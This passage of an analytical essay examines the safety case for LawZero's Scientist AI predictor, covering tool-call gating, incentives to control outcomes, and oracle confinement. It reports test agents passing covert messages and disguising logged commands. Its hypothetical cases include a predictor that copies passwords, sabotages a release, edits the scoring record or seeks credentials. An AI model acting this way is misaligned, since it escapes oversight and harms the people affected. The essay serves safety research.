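The argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could concentrate on them only by accident. Nobody can compute either factor in practice. LawZero suggests training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare if it found many of them, but it could not establish the claim.

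### The freedom of the Explainer

The Explainer gives the theory an easy first test on intermediate steps. Asking it for statements is a tool call that only computes. The law of total probability then gives a result that LawZero does not state but that follows from its definitions. For any latent statement, with $z$ standing for its truth or falsity,

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z).$$

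The left side does not mention $z$. A predictor with exact probabilities therefore reaches the same answer whichever statement the Explainer proposes. Here are three candidates for the release forecast, with invented probabilities, except that the one for rain is the output in LawZero's sample query:

| Statement | Chance that it is true | Chance of shipping on time if true | Chance of shipping on time if false | Average |
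|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has already written a fix | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| The lead maintainer is away in February | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In practice the system samples truth values instead of summing over them, which adds some noise. With 100 samples, the first statement adds 0.0003 to the expected squared error, the second adds 0.00015, and the irrelevant statement about rain adds nothing. So an exact predictor, which doesn't need an Explainer, has a very slightly lower loss with the irrelevant statement.

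An Explainer's statements can help an imperfect predictor, which may misjudge the release when asked directly but have a good idea of how often fixes are ready in time. The loss then favours statements that bring the answer closer to the posterior, but it doesn't distinguish between statements that leave equal errors. If the posterior is 0.30, a line of explanation that leads to 0.27 and one that leads to 0.33 both add 0.0009 to the expected Brier loss, so an Explainer with a hidden aim could favour either. The answer loss alone therefore doesn't determine what the Explainer proposes. Any further constraint has to come from elsewhere, such as training the Explainer towards a target distribution over statements.

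LawZero gives several reasons why this freedom is tolerable. The Explainer only proposes statements, and the predictor assigns every probability. A misleading explanation has to pass through a chain of these probabilities, and the training objective penalises inconsistencies between them. The statements are in ordinary language, so people can read them. The Explainer must also cover certain subjects, such as whether somebody's claim is true when a query involves that claim.

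Fornasiere and colleagues make the same argument about a "generator", which explores hypotheses, and an "estimator", which judges them. They hold only the estimator to a high standard of neutrality. The generator may produce self-serving arguments as long as something neutral evaluates them afterwards. They draw on the theory of proof systems, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

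That analogy is helpful, but it makes the estimator seem more reliable than it is. In a proof system, the verifier rejects false claims with high probability whatever the prover does. A trained network has no such guarantee, and a generator that tries enough arguments may find one that the network misjudges. Bengio accepted a version of this point after his talk, saying that designers would need to make sure that agents don't exploit adversarial attacks on the guardrail.

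The theorem already covers the Explainer for harm that comes through the answer, though. The safety case uses $Q$ for the full prediction, including any averaging over latent statements, so if the Explainer's suggestions lower the estimates of harm, the combination counts as a dangerous predictor. The notation leaves out any effect an intermediate step has besides changing the answer. This omission is minor for the Explainer, which writes text inside the system, but it matters more for a tool call, which may run on somebody else's computer.

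### Where the proof stops

The safety case measures the danger of a predictor by its released answers:

$$a_H(Q)=\Big[\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid\operatorname{do}(\text{release guarded answers}))-\operatorname{logit}P(H\mid\operatorname{do}(\text{release nothing}))\Big]_+.$$

The probabilities here come from the exact posterior. LawZero does not discuss what this definition implies for tool calls, but most of it follows from the usual rules for causal models. An intervention changes only what is downstream of it. A call the system made while forming its answer is upstream of the release, so the call's effects appear in both terms.

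Suppose a script that works out the 0.30 also copies some passwords to an outside server, which raises the chance of a designated harm from 0.1% to 2%. That chance is 2% if the scaffold releases the answer and 2% if it withholds it. The difference in log-odds is zero, and the predictor does not count as dangerous. Compared with never running the script, the log-odds rose by about 3.0. The Guardrail makes the same comparison at the same late stage, so it would not object either. (If an earlier released answer had prompted the call, the call would be downstream of that release and would count.)

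LawZero says that if the system's outputs can't influence the harm, the set of dangerous predictors is empty. This is true by definition, and it is reasonable for a predictor that makes no tool calls. But if the predictor does make tool calls, the password script would count as harmless under the theorem.

This is not a mistake in the proof, because the predictor it describes has no calls to count. But the bound doesn't carry over to a predictor that picks its own calls. The safety case excludes the design of a Scientist AI agent with tool use from its scope and leaves the safety of agentic scaffolds to future work. LawZero says it is now researching such extensions.

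The argument that dangerous predictors are rare would also need rebuilding. An appendix to the safety case refines the bound and estimates the dangerous fraction within a band of equal loss as at most

$$\exp\big[K_B(t)+K_B^{\mu}+\ln N_H-d_B\Psi_B\big].$$

The first two terms measure how far training and initialisation happen to favour dangerous predictors, and $N_H$ is the number of patterns of error that could produce the harm. The last term makes the bound small. Here $d_B$ is the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ, roughly the number of possible queries, and $\Psi_B$ measures how strongly the geometry of the band disfavours the harmful patterns. Remark B.4 acknowledges that if the harmful deviations lie along flat directions, where changes barely affect the loss and there are many predictors, $\Psi_B$ may shrink and the protection can then collapse.

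For a network that produces tool calls as well as answers, loss-neutral calls are flat directions. This is again an inference, but it follows directly from the definition of a loss-neutral call. Consequence invariance doesn't help much here, because it ensures that training never rewards the network for copying passwords but doesn't make training discourage the copying.

A loss that is flat across tool calls does not by itself make harmful calls common. A randomly initialised network would fill its unscored calls with gibberish, and LawZero intends its predictor to start from random weights. However, the tool-using forecasters in current research are language models, which can already write working scripts and have learned from much text about people pursuing goals. Harmful tool policies could be far less rare among those of equal loss near that starting point than near random weights.

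Tool calls may also cause harm with much less coordination. LawZero restricts its argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, and the chatbot example multiplies 10,000 small probabilities. But a script that copies passwords has to run only once, so if 1% of policies would run it, 1% of policies are dangerous.

### A gate on every call

The natural fix is to treat each call as an action and query the predictor about it beforehand. LawZero's researchers have described most of this approach. Fornasiere and colleagues already make the generator's affordances depend on the estimator's approval. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, apply the check to consequential actions in general. In their example, a scaffold proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, to interrupt an essential service, or to open a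 new weakness. The surrounding code compares these estimates with fixed thresholds and allows the action, refers it to a person, or falls back on something safer.

Applied to a single tool call $a$, the Guardrail's comparison would become

$$\Delta(c,a)=\Big[\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\operatorname{do}(\text{make call }a))-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\operatorname{do}(\text{make no call}))\Big]_+.$$

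This formula is an extrapolation from the safety case and does not appear in it. With accurate estimates, the password script would score about 3.0, and a sensible threshold would block it.

To bring such a system under the theorem, someone would first have to redefine danger by comparing a system that makes gated calls and releases gated answers with one that does neither. The training objective would also have to change. LawZero requires it to give real weight to questions about harm from released predictions, and it would have to give real weight to questions about harm from calls as well. This second set of questions is much larger, because a call can contain any program, and it can be hard to tell what a program does from its text.

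The gate also needs a safe default. LawZero assumes in its comparison that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and says other cases need separate analysis. Refusing a tool call is usually cautious too, but stopping partway through a sequence of calls, for example while a database is locked, could do more damage than finishing.

Search requests that each carry a small piece of a hidden message may all look innocent, but their small risks can add up. LawZero raises the same problem for released answers and suggests a risk budget for the whole run. With a limit of 0.1 in log-odds and twenty calls, each call could use 0.005. An even split works only if the risks roughly add. Two calls that are harmless on their own may do harm together, as with the encrypted file and its key, so the gate has to evaluate each call in light of the transcript so far.

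Finally, the gate must detect what each call actually does. Lu and Bengio recount an incident from mid-2026 that shows how hard this can be. OpenAI was testing AI agents on security challenges in an isolated environment with a shared service for installing software packages. The agents discovered they could use it to leave notes for agents in other test sessions. After a rebuild erased the notes, they wrote messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some also developed ways to make the activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. The automated grader checked only whether the final answer was correct.

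These were agents pursuing a goal, not predictors, and they had far more freedom than LawZero would allow. But a gate that approved all package installations without checking each one would have missed the notes. Lu and Bengio recommend a separate monitor that receives a copy of every action and all network traffic through a one-way channel, so that the agent cannot detect the monitor or write to it. A predictor's gate would need something similar, because the quality of a harm estimate depends on how well the call is described.

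Even a perfect gate would leave some of the freedom in the release example. Test A and Test B harm nobody, so the gate would allow both, and whoever chose between them would still influence whether the company booked its campaign. If the scaffold is ordinary code, engineers can settle the choice with a written rule, much as Heitzig settles the choice among forecasts: run the test with the lowest expected loss, and break ties alphabetically. That works for a short list of sources, but it is much harder to write down in advance what a forecaster should search for next on an unfamiliar question. The safety case therefore allows for a learned component that selects the calls. That component should judge a call by whether it improves the predictor's training objective, not by its effect on the world. This standard is sensible, but it is still a loss on answers, so a network again chooses among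 calls that tie under it.

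## The view that choosing tool calls makes a predictor an agent

LawZero assumes in its design that engineers can separate tool use from prediction. Since at least 2012, other writers have argued that this separation makes predictions less accurate. In their view, a final-answer loss rewards goal-directed planning of tool calls rather than merely permitting it, and a predictor that plans its calls is already an agent.

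### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that a charity working on safe AI agents had neglected a safer option, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then shows the result to a user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all software, and so could leave the execution out.

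By this test, a predictor with tools is partly an agent. It displays its forecast and leaves the user to act on it, but it works out which tool call would help most and makes that call itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the charity, replied that most of the difficulty lies in the calculation step. A program can't score every possible action on a hard problem, so it has to choose which ones to consider. Researchers took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves always suffice to solve a Rubik's Cube, and they had to invent new algorithms and run them on a computer cluster. A planner that outdid people on such problems would also have to write and run new code before it displayed anything. Yudkowsky added that much software acts without asking the user first, as when a car applies stability control.

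A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described a similar drift in everyday work. Once a script answers a question reliably, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible.

The writer Gwern took the argument further in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the case is economic. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision, better software can at most double the speed. Gwern also claims that agents will be better at prediction, because the methods that learn which actions to take can also learn which data to read, how long to compute and which outside tools to use.

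Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it does whatever a tool would do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough training data to learn when not to act.

Choosing which points to have labelled can greatly reduce the number of examples a predictor needs. Suppose it must find the threshold between 0 and 1 above which every example has the label "late". With labelled examples at random points, it needs on the order of 1,000 to locate the threshold to within 0.001. If it chooses each point to halve the remaining interval, it needs about 10. In general, for a target error of $\varepsilon$, the number of examples falls from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

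This is good evidence that choosing data adaptively is valuable, but it doesn't show that a learned agent must choose it. Halving an interval takes a few lines of ordinary code, which LawZero's scaffold could include. The case for a learned tool policy therefore rests mainly on questions too unfamiliar for such rules. Gwern's proof also covers only the best policy in the larger set, which also contains more harmful policies.

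Critics of Scientist AI make a related point about science, where actively seeking information tends to work best. Suppose releases with more beta testers tend to ship late. The testers may cause delays by finding bugs, or late releases may have time to attract more testers. The past record fits both explanations, but an experiment that assigned testers at random would distinguish them.

Being unable to run experiments hardly matters for a simple forecast, because a predictor can use a correlation without knowing its cause. It matters more for LawZero's Guardrail, because its estimates of harm are causal. A predictor can learn some causal relationships without experiments, since causes come before effects and people have written a great deal about what causes what. Bengio and colleagues also argue that predicted probabilities can guide the design of experiments without a reinforcement-learning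 agent. Still, a system that can run its own experiments will sometimes learn things that a passive one can't.

### Planning for a better forecast

The standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of the world is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some hidden state $s$, and the agent takes an action $a$. The world then moves to a state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$, and the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $O(s',a,o)$. The agent's belief $b$ is its posterior over the hidden states, which it updates by Bayes' rule:

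$$b^{a,o}(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

In an ordinary POMDP, the reward depends on the state and the action. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) lets the reward depend on the belief instead, which suits tasks such as surveillance, where the aim is to gain information. The paper proves that if the reward is a convex function of the belief, the best achievable total reward is too, so existing planning algorithms need only limited changes.

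A final-answer loss produces a problem of this kind. Let $G(b)$ be the expected loss of a predictor that stops and reports its posterior, which for the Brier score is $q(1-q)$. With $n$ calls left, the lowest expected loss it can achieve is

$$L_n(b)=\min\Big\{G(b),\ \min_a\sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,L_{n-1}(b^{a,o})\Big\},\qquad L_0(b)=G(b).$$

The predictor can answer now, or it can make call $a$, receive reply $o$ and continue from its new belief. Training scores only the final answer, but working backwards from that score gives a value to every earlier call. A game-playing program uses the same kind of recursion to choose its moves.

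*Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) shows that rewarding correct predictions approximates rewarding low uncertainty. As in Gneiting and Raftery's picture of scoring rules, each guess corresponds to a line that touches a convex curve, which here is the negative entropy. For a yes-or-no question, a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one stays within about 0.31 of the curve, after a constant shift. Under the log score, the predictor can report any probability, so the gap disappears. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) proves that a problem with belief-based rewards has an equivalent with rewards for predictions, and vice versa, in which corresponding policies have the same value.

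Satsangi and colleagues also built such a system, in which one network chooses which sensors to read and another predicts from the readings. Reinforcement learning trains the first network to choose sensors that help the second predict. They used the system to track people in a shopping mall and to classify images from partial views. The sensor-choosing network is a learned tool policy and an agent in the technical sense used in reinforcement learning.

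Choosing tool calls well may require planning several calls ahead. Suppose the package with no past releases starts at a probability of 0.5, and the predictor may make two calls. The encrypted file from the earlier example contains the maintainers' final decision about the date, and its key is on another server. Neither the file nor the key is useful alone, so a predictor that considers one call at a time will read the status database and then the separate source, for an expected log loss of 0.179. A predictor that plans both calls together will fetch the key and open the file, for a loss of zero.

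This is probably the most worrying consequence of the formal argument. The loss rewards the predictor for obtaining a key whose only value is the access it gives later. People who worry about AI agents expect them to seek credentials and computing power because these help with almost any goal, including accurate prediction.

Tool calls that only compute also raise a planning problem. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision, minus a penalty for computing. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes the resulting decision process, in which the states are beliefs and the actions are computations. The reward for a good decision comes only when deliberation stops, much as a final-answer loss is computed only once the predictor answers.

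In the simulation from the first release example, $n$ usable draws add $0.21/n$ to the expected Brier loss. If each draw also adds a penalty of 0.000001 to the loss, the total is lowest at $n=\sqrt{0.21/0.000001}$, or about 458 draws. Most reasoning has no such formula. A simple rule is to continue whenever one more computation would reduce the expected loss by more than its penalty. *Selecting Computations* (2014) proves that the best policy continues whenever this rule does. But the rule can stop too early when two steps are useful only together, as with the file and the key.

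Choosing tool calls makes a predictor an agent in a limited sense. A predictor that chooses its calls well meets both parts of Bengio and colleagues' definition of an agent, because it has a choice of actions and behaves as if it preferred less uncertainty to more. How dangerous this is depends on whether its calls can reduce uncertainty by means other than learning.

### Calls that change the outcome

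An outcome-changing call alters the event in question, or the record of it, as well as the predictor's knowledge. Suppose the predictor sends the maintainers a fix that raises the chance of an on-time release from 50% to 99%. It then reports 0.99, which is the correct probability, and its expected log loss is

$$-0.99\ln 0.99-0.01\ln 0.01=0.056.$$

| What the predictor does | Chance of an on-time release | Expected log loss | Expected Brier loss |
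|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 50% | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| Reads the 90% reliable database | 50% | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| Reads the database and a separate source | 50% | 0.179 | 0.055 |
| Sends the fix | 99% | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| Breaks the build server | 1% | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| Changes the recorded outcome to "on time" | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A database would have to be 99% reliable to match the fix. Breaking the server is just as good under either loss, because it makes the outcome equally certain. Sabotage is also often easier than repair. If the training code takes the outcome from a record that the predictor can edit, the predictor can do even better by changing the record and reporting a probability of 1.

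Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warned of the same problem with human forecasters. A company that runs an internal prediction market on whether a product will ship may give its staff a financial incentive to sabotage the product. They characterised the proper scoring rules that never reward forecasters for harming whoever commissions the forecast.

A rule with this property is easy to build for the release question. It gives one point for an on-time release and subtracts the Brier score. The extra point doesn't depend on the report, so the rule is still strictly proper, and an honest forecaster expects a score of $q-q(1-q)=q^2$. That score rises with the chance of release, so the forecaster no longer gains from sabotage. But it now gains a lot by sending the fix, and the designer has to know which outcome is worse for every question. This could work for one company and its product, but it would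 be hard to apply to a predictor that answers questions about everything.

Strict propriety doesn't prevent this because the theory assumes that forecasters can't influence events. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Most research that drops it studies forecasts that influence events by being published. Suppose that publishing a forecast of $p$ makes the chance of release $0.1+0.8p$. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 0.50, and its expected Brier loss of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. A forecast of 1 makes the chance 0.90 and has an expected loss of only 0.10, as does a forecast of 0, which makes the chance 0.10.

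*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper scoring rules can reward experts for this kind of manipulation. The toy simulations in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) often produced prediction errors of more than 5 to 10%. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule elicits correct forecasts in all such settings.

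With a tool call, the predictor influences the outcome in one act and reports its forecast in another. After sending the fix, it minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0.99, which is accurate. As with Tests A and B, an auditor who only compared forecasts with outcomes would find nothing wrong.

The separation also weakens one proposed remedy. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers an adviser who forecasts the results of possible decisions and gains accuracy by steering the decision-maker towards the more predictable ones. Zero-sum competition between several advisers removes this incentive. Similarly, if two competing predictors both know about a fix, sending it gives neither an advantage. But if one sends it secretly and reports 0.99 while its rival reports 0.50, the sender's expected lead in log loss is about 0.64. Competition would help with tool calls only if the predictors could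 see each other's transcripts.

### Incentives to learn and incentives to control

A predictor that reads the bug list and one that sends a fix both reduce their expected loss. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to distinguish their incentives. These diagrams have nodes for a decision, a utility and the other relevant variables. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into the decision marks something the agent knows when it decides.

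Treating a predictor's report as its decision shows what the predictor gains by learning a variable. A variable has value of information if knowing it before the decision would raise the best achievable utility. The variable must not be an effect of the decision, and it must still be statistically connected to the utility given everything else the agent knows. The mirror therefore has no value of information for a predictor that has already read the database.

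To see what the predictor gains from control, we can treat a tool call as the decision and assume that an honest report follows. A diagram allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. Under a final-answer loss, the outcome always affects the utility. So there can be an incentive to control the release or the record only if some call can affect that variable.

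Everitt and colleagues distinguish this incentive from value of control, which a variable has if the agent would benefit from setting it, whether or not the agent can. A predictor that cannot affect the release date would still score better if it could. Giving it a tool that affects the project can therefore create an incentive to control the release date without any change in the loss.

Some incentives to control something exist only because control would provide better information. For example, a predictor might ask the maintainers to update a stale status page only to make the page more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) identifies this type of incentive. Such incentives look fairly benign, but the same reasoning would favour hiding a microphone in the maintainers' office.

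If a diagram contains the chain of arrows, some possible numbers would create an incentive, though the actual ones might not. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is. Without the chain, there is no incentive whatever the numbers are, so breaking the chain is safer than arguing that the incentive is weak.

The definition also leaves out side effects, such as the copied passwords in the earlier example, because nothing leads from them to the loss.

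Everitt and colleagues show how a designer can remove a system's incentive to influence users by changing its objective. A system that recommends posts may provoke strong emotions because emotional users click more predictably. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. For a forecaster predicting whether a package will ship, the equivalent would be a score based on whether the package would have shipped without any tool calls. But once the forecaster has sent a fix, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, and estimating that requires another predictor that people already trust.

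### Where the incentive to control disappears

A simpler way to break the chain is to train on outcomes that are already fixed. If the question is about last year's release and the tools read archived copies of the database, sending a fix can't change the outcome. Satsangi and colleagues trained their system on data that already had labels. The system must also be unable to change the record used to score it. If the training code checks a live web page for the result after each run, editing that page to match the prediction will lower the loss, even if the package shipped years ago. LawZero's rule of consequence invariance excludes rewards for real-world effects on similar grounds.

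Scoring each question separately also narrows the incentive. One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that each question accounts for all of an oracle's utility, so the oracle has no motive to influence later questions. Suppose a predictor is asked about the same package every month and could make every later question easy by persuading the maintainers to adopt a rigid release calendar. Training would reward this if it added up the losses across months, but not if it credited each call only with the loss on its own question. But the fix helps with the current question, so separate scoring still rewards it.

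Another reply is that the predictor does plan but has no aims about the world. A planner whose only goal is information has no preference about whether the package ships. *Convex Stochastic Dominance in Bayesian Localization, Filtering and Controlled Sensing POMDPs* (2019) formalizes this case, in which the agent's action affects the accuracy of its observations but not the process it observes. In the notation above, $O$ depends on $a$ but $T$ does not.

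This restriction makes such a planner much less worrying than an agent with a stake in the release. But it limits the planner's goals more than the actions it takes to reach them, since a planner with no interest in the outcome would still fetch the key. Planning over beliefs isn't always benign either. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) notes that the same framework also applies to covert control, where the aim is to increase uncertainty.

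These replies are weakest when calls can reach live systems during training. Suppose a developer asks about version 4.0 on 8 February, lets the predictor use real tools and computes the loss on 1 March. The reply about fixed outcomes fails because the outcome is still open when the predictor acts. Separate scoring works as before but doesn't help, since the fix lowers the loss on the same question. The reply about narrow aims also fails, because it depends on calls not changing $T$. If they can change it, the easiest way to reduce uncertainty about an event may be to cause the event.

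| | Outcome fixed and stored before the run | Outcome still open |
|---|---|---|
| Calls reach only saved copies | Incentive to learn | Incentive to learn |
| Calls reach live systems | Incentive to learn; harmful side effects earn nothing and cost nothing | Incentives to learn and to control |

Giving the predictor read-only access to the project's servers doesn't fully solve this. An email asking the maintainers whether they are on schedule requests information, but it may also remind them to work on the release. If daily emails raised the chance of release to 99%, the loss would reward the emails as much as the fix.

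Developers have good reason to want questions that are still open, because a language model may have read the answers to old ones. They can get most of the benefit by saving the relevant sources on 8 February, waiting until 1 March has passed, and then training the predictor on the saved copies. However, the predictor can then get replies only from sources that somebody thought to save.

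## The view that the tools should be restricted

Saved copies stop a predictor from gaining by changing an outcome. They may also help with tool calls that don't affect its loss. For example, a script that copies passwords to an outside server is harmless on a machine with no passwords and no network connection. More generally, if no available call can change anything outside the transcript, a designer need not care which of several calls with the same loss the predictor makes.

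### The condition

Let $h$ be the transcript so far, and let $a$ and $a'$ be any two things the predictor could do next, including nothing. Let $W$ be any variable outside the transcript, such as the release date or the contents of someone's server. The no-outside-effect condition is that

$$P(W=w\mid h,\operatorname{do}(a))\;=\;P(W=w\mid h,\operatorname{do}(a'))$$

for every such variable, value, transcript and pair of calls. Both sides assume that the predictor then stops and that the scaffold releases the same fixed answer.

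Calls can still be informative under this condition. The reply to a call may depend on the release date, as long as the release date does not depend on the call. Reading the reply then changes the predictor's probability for $W$, but making the call does not change $W$.

The condition must hold for every transcript, not just on average. Suppose the release is equally likely to be on time or late, and one call would reverse whichever was going to happen. A predictor that made this call blindly would leave the chance of an on-time release at 50%. But if it first read the 90% reliable database and made the call only when the listing was "behind", the chance would rise to 90%.

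If the condition holds, the predictor's calls cannot make any harm more likely, except through the answer. The last call makes no difference, whatever came before it, so we can ignore it. The call before it is then the last one, and the same argument applies, and so on back to the first call. If the condition holds only approximately, so that no single call can change the probability of any outside event by more than $\varepsilon$, then $n$ calls can change it by at most $n\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, twenty calls can raise the probability of any harm by at most 0.002.

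LawZero's safety case compares releasing an answer with withholding it, so it leaves out any harm from earlier tool calls. The condition would also close this gap, because those calls would cause no harm.

Under this condition, the predictor could still influence events through its answer or its transcript. Even if Test A and Test B both read from saved files, the predictor could influence the company's campaign by choosing between them. A message hidden in the wording of a query would reach any developers who read the transcript, or any model trained on it, even if the query itself stayed inside the machine. Deleting every transcript would prevent this, but then nobody could check the calls.

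### Ranking the tools

| Tool | What the predictor can gain | What a call can change outside |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) | Better use of the evidence it has | Power use and running time |
| Frozen document store inside the sandbox | Anything somebody saved | Power use and running time |
| Live, read-only search | Anything published so far | Server logs, and whatever the recipient does with the request |
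| Another model | That model's knowledge and reasoning | Anything that model or its operator can change |
| Write access | The results of its own experiments | Anything the permission covers |

The frozen store seems to offer the best tradeoff in this table, because it brings in evidence and adds no more outside effects than computation does.

A request made with "read-only" permission can still have effects. Some web links cancel a subscription or confirm an order as soon as someone opens them. Even an ordinary search sends its wording, including any hidden message, to whoever runs the server.

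On this view, whether to restrict access to another model depends on how that model runs. A copy inside the same sandbox, with no tools and no memory of earlier conversations, only adds computation. A commercial model that can browse the web and send email gives the predictor indirect access to both.

These rankings are based on the worst call each tool allows, not the typical one, because the predictor picks the calls and a final-answer loss doesn't discourage even the worst ones if they don't affect the loss. The ranking may seem harsh for web search, which is nearly always harmless.

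### Confining the system

The idea of restricting a question-answering system predates language-model forecasters. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They worried that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future, and noted that correcting such goals had proved harder than people expected. An oracle seems to avoid much of this problem, but they found considerable challenges in controlling even such a narrow system.

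One difficulty is that people act on the answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that an oracle could therefore count as an agent that acts through its users.

Later designs therefore also restrict the answers. A low-bandwidth oracle can transmit only a limited amount of information, for example by choosing from a short list. The same restriction could apply to tool calls. If a predictor chose from a menu of eight fixed queries instead of writing its own, each choice would carry at most 3 bits, and the predictor could not write a program into a query.

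*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines confinement with a theorem about the confined system's incentives. Its design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), is a reinforcement-learning agent on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the remaining steps give no reward.

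By the time the agent's words can affect the outside world, it can gain no more reward from that episode. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, it therefore has no incentive to control the outside world.

However, an agent acts on its beliefs, which could be wrong. The computer stores the rewards in its memory. The agent might come to believe that the value in memory later on is the one that counts, and try to trick the operator into having someone alter it after the operator leaves the room. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the true one does.

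Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that may use $\ell$ cells of memory gets a prior weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate those events before the episode ends, so it needs more memory than a model in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens.

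They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. Their theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big(\text{from some episode onwards, the agent always uses a benign model}\big)=1.$$

It relies on several assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models the agent considers. The set of models must then be so large that nobody could run the algorithm.
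- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one. As a first check, Cohen and colleagues looked at successful agents on a public leaderboard and found that those for larger environments tended to use larger networks. They say this does not settle the matter.
- Nobody tampers with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

The theorem also doesn't cover the episodes before the agent settles on benign models. For that period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

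The theorem removes an incentive to affect the outside world, but it doesn't prevent such effects. Suppose two pieces of advice earn the same reward, but one would lead to a disaster a week after the operator leaves. The agent has no reason to prefer either, and its definition lets it break such ties arbitrarily. Loss-neutral calls raise the same problem. A reward that ignores outside effects can't protect against them, so the protection has to come from the walls of the room.

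A room that contains a search engine is not sealed. The design also suits questions that can be scored immediately. If the operator asks on 8 February about a release due by 1 March, the episode has to last three weeks, and the room must stay sealed throughout. The operator can reward an answer about last year's release within minutes if the room contains an archive.

### Asking as if the system had no effect

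A less restrictive proposal is to leave the system connected and change the question. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, Bengio and colleagues would ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which they describe as virtually sandboxing the AI. For experiments, they would similarly treat the AI's computations as outside the hypothetical world, so that it does not plan to tamper with its own sources.

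This works for the answer because the answer is what the question is about, but it does not work for calls the predictor has already made. Suppose the predictor has sent the maintainers the fix, and the question is how likely an on-time release would be if someone deleted the forecast. The correct answer is 0.99, since deleting the forecast does not take back the fix. If the question also includes the assumption that none of the predictor's calls had any effect, the correct answer is 0.50, but the maintainers still have the fix. Similarly, if a call ran a script that copied passwords to someone else's server, the passwords are still there.

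The stronger stipulation, that no call had any effect, can also backfire. If the transcript contains a note from the maintainers thanking the predictor for the fix, the note contradicts the stipulation. As with other contradictory questions, any answer would then satisfy the training objective, so the predictor would have the freedom that the stipulation was supposed to remove. A causal model can avoid the contradiction by treating the stipulation as an intervention, but it must then determine which replies would have been the same without the calls.

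If the tools satisfy the no-outside-effect condition, the stipulation about the calls is true. So the hypothetical question is useful when the tools are also restricted, but it is a poor substitute for restricting them.

### Whether an informative tool can be free of effects

Getting a live reply requires sending a request, and the recipient can learn something from that request. If a software project's maintainers notice that a well-known forecasting service keeps looking up one bug, they may decide to fix it. A trader who learned that the same service was reading about a company's debts might sell the company's shares.

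An informative tool can still meet the condition, at least in principle, if someone copies the source in bulk beforehand, because the condition compares the predictor's possible calls with each other. Suppose the scaffold downloads the whole status database every night, whatever questions people have asked, and the predictor reads only the copy. The maintainers then see the same traffic whichever records the predictor looks up. The download has effects, but they don't depend on which calls the predictor makes.

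Copying is practical for a database of software releases, but nobody can copy the entire web every night, and the owner of a commercial model is unlikely to hand over a copy. A query to such a model may have effects even if the model has no tools, because its owner may keep the conversation and train the next version on it.

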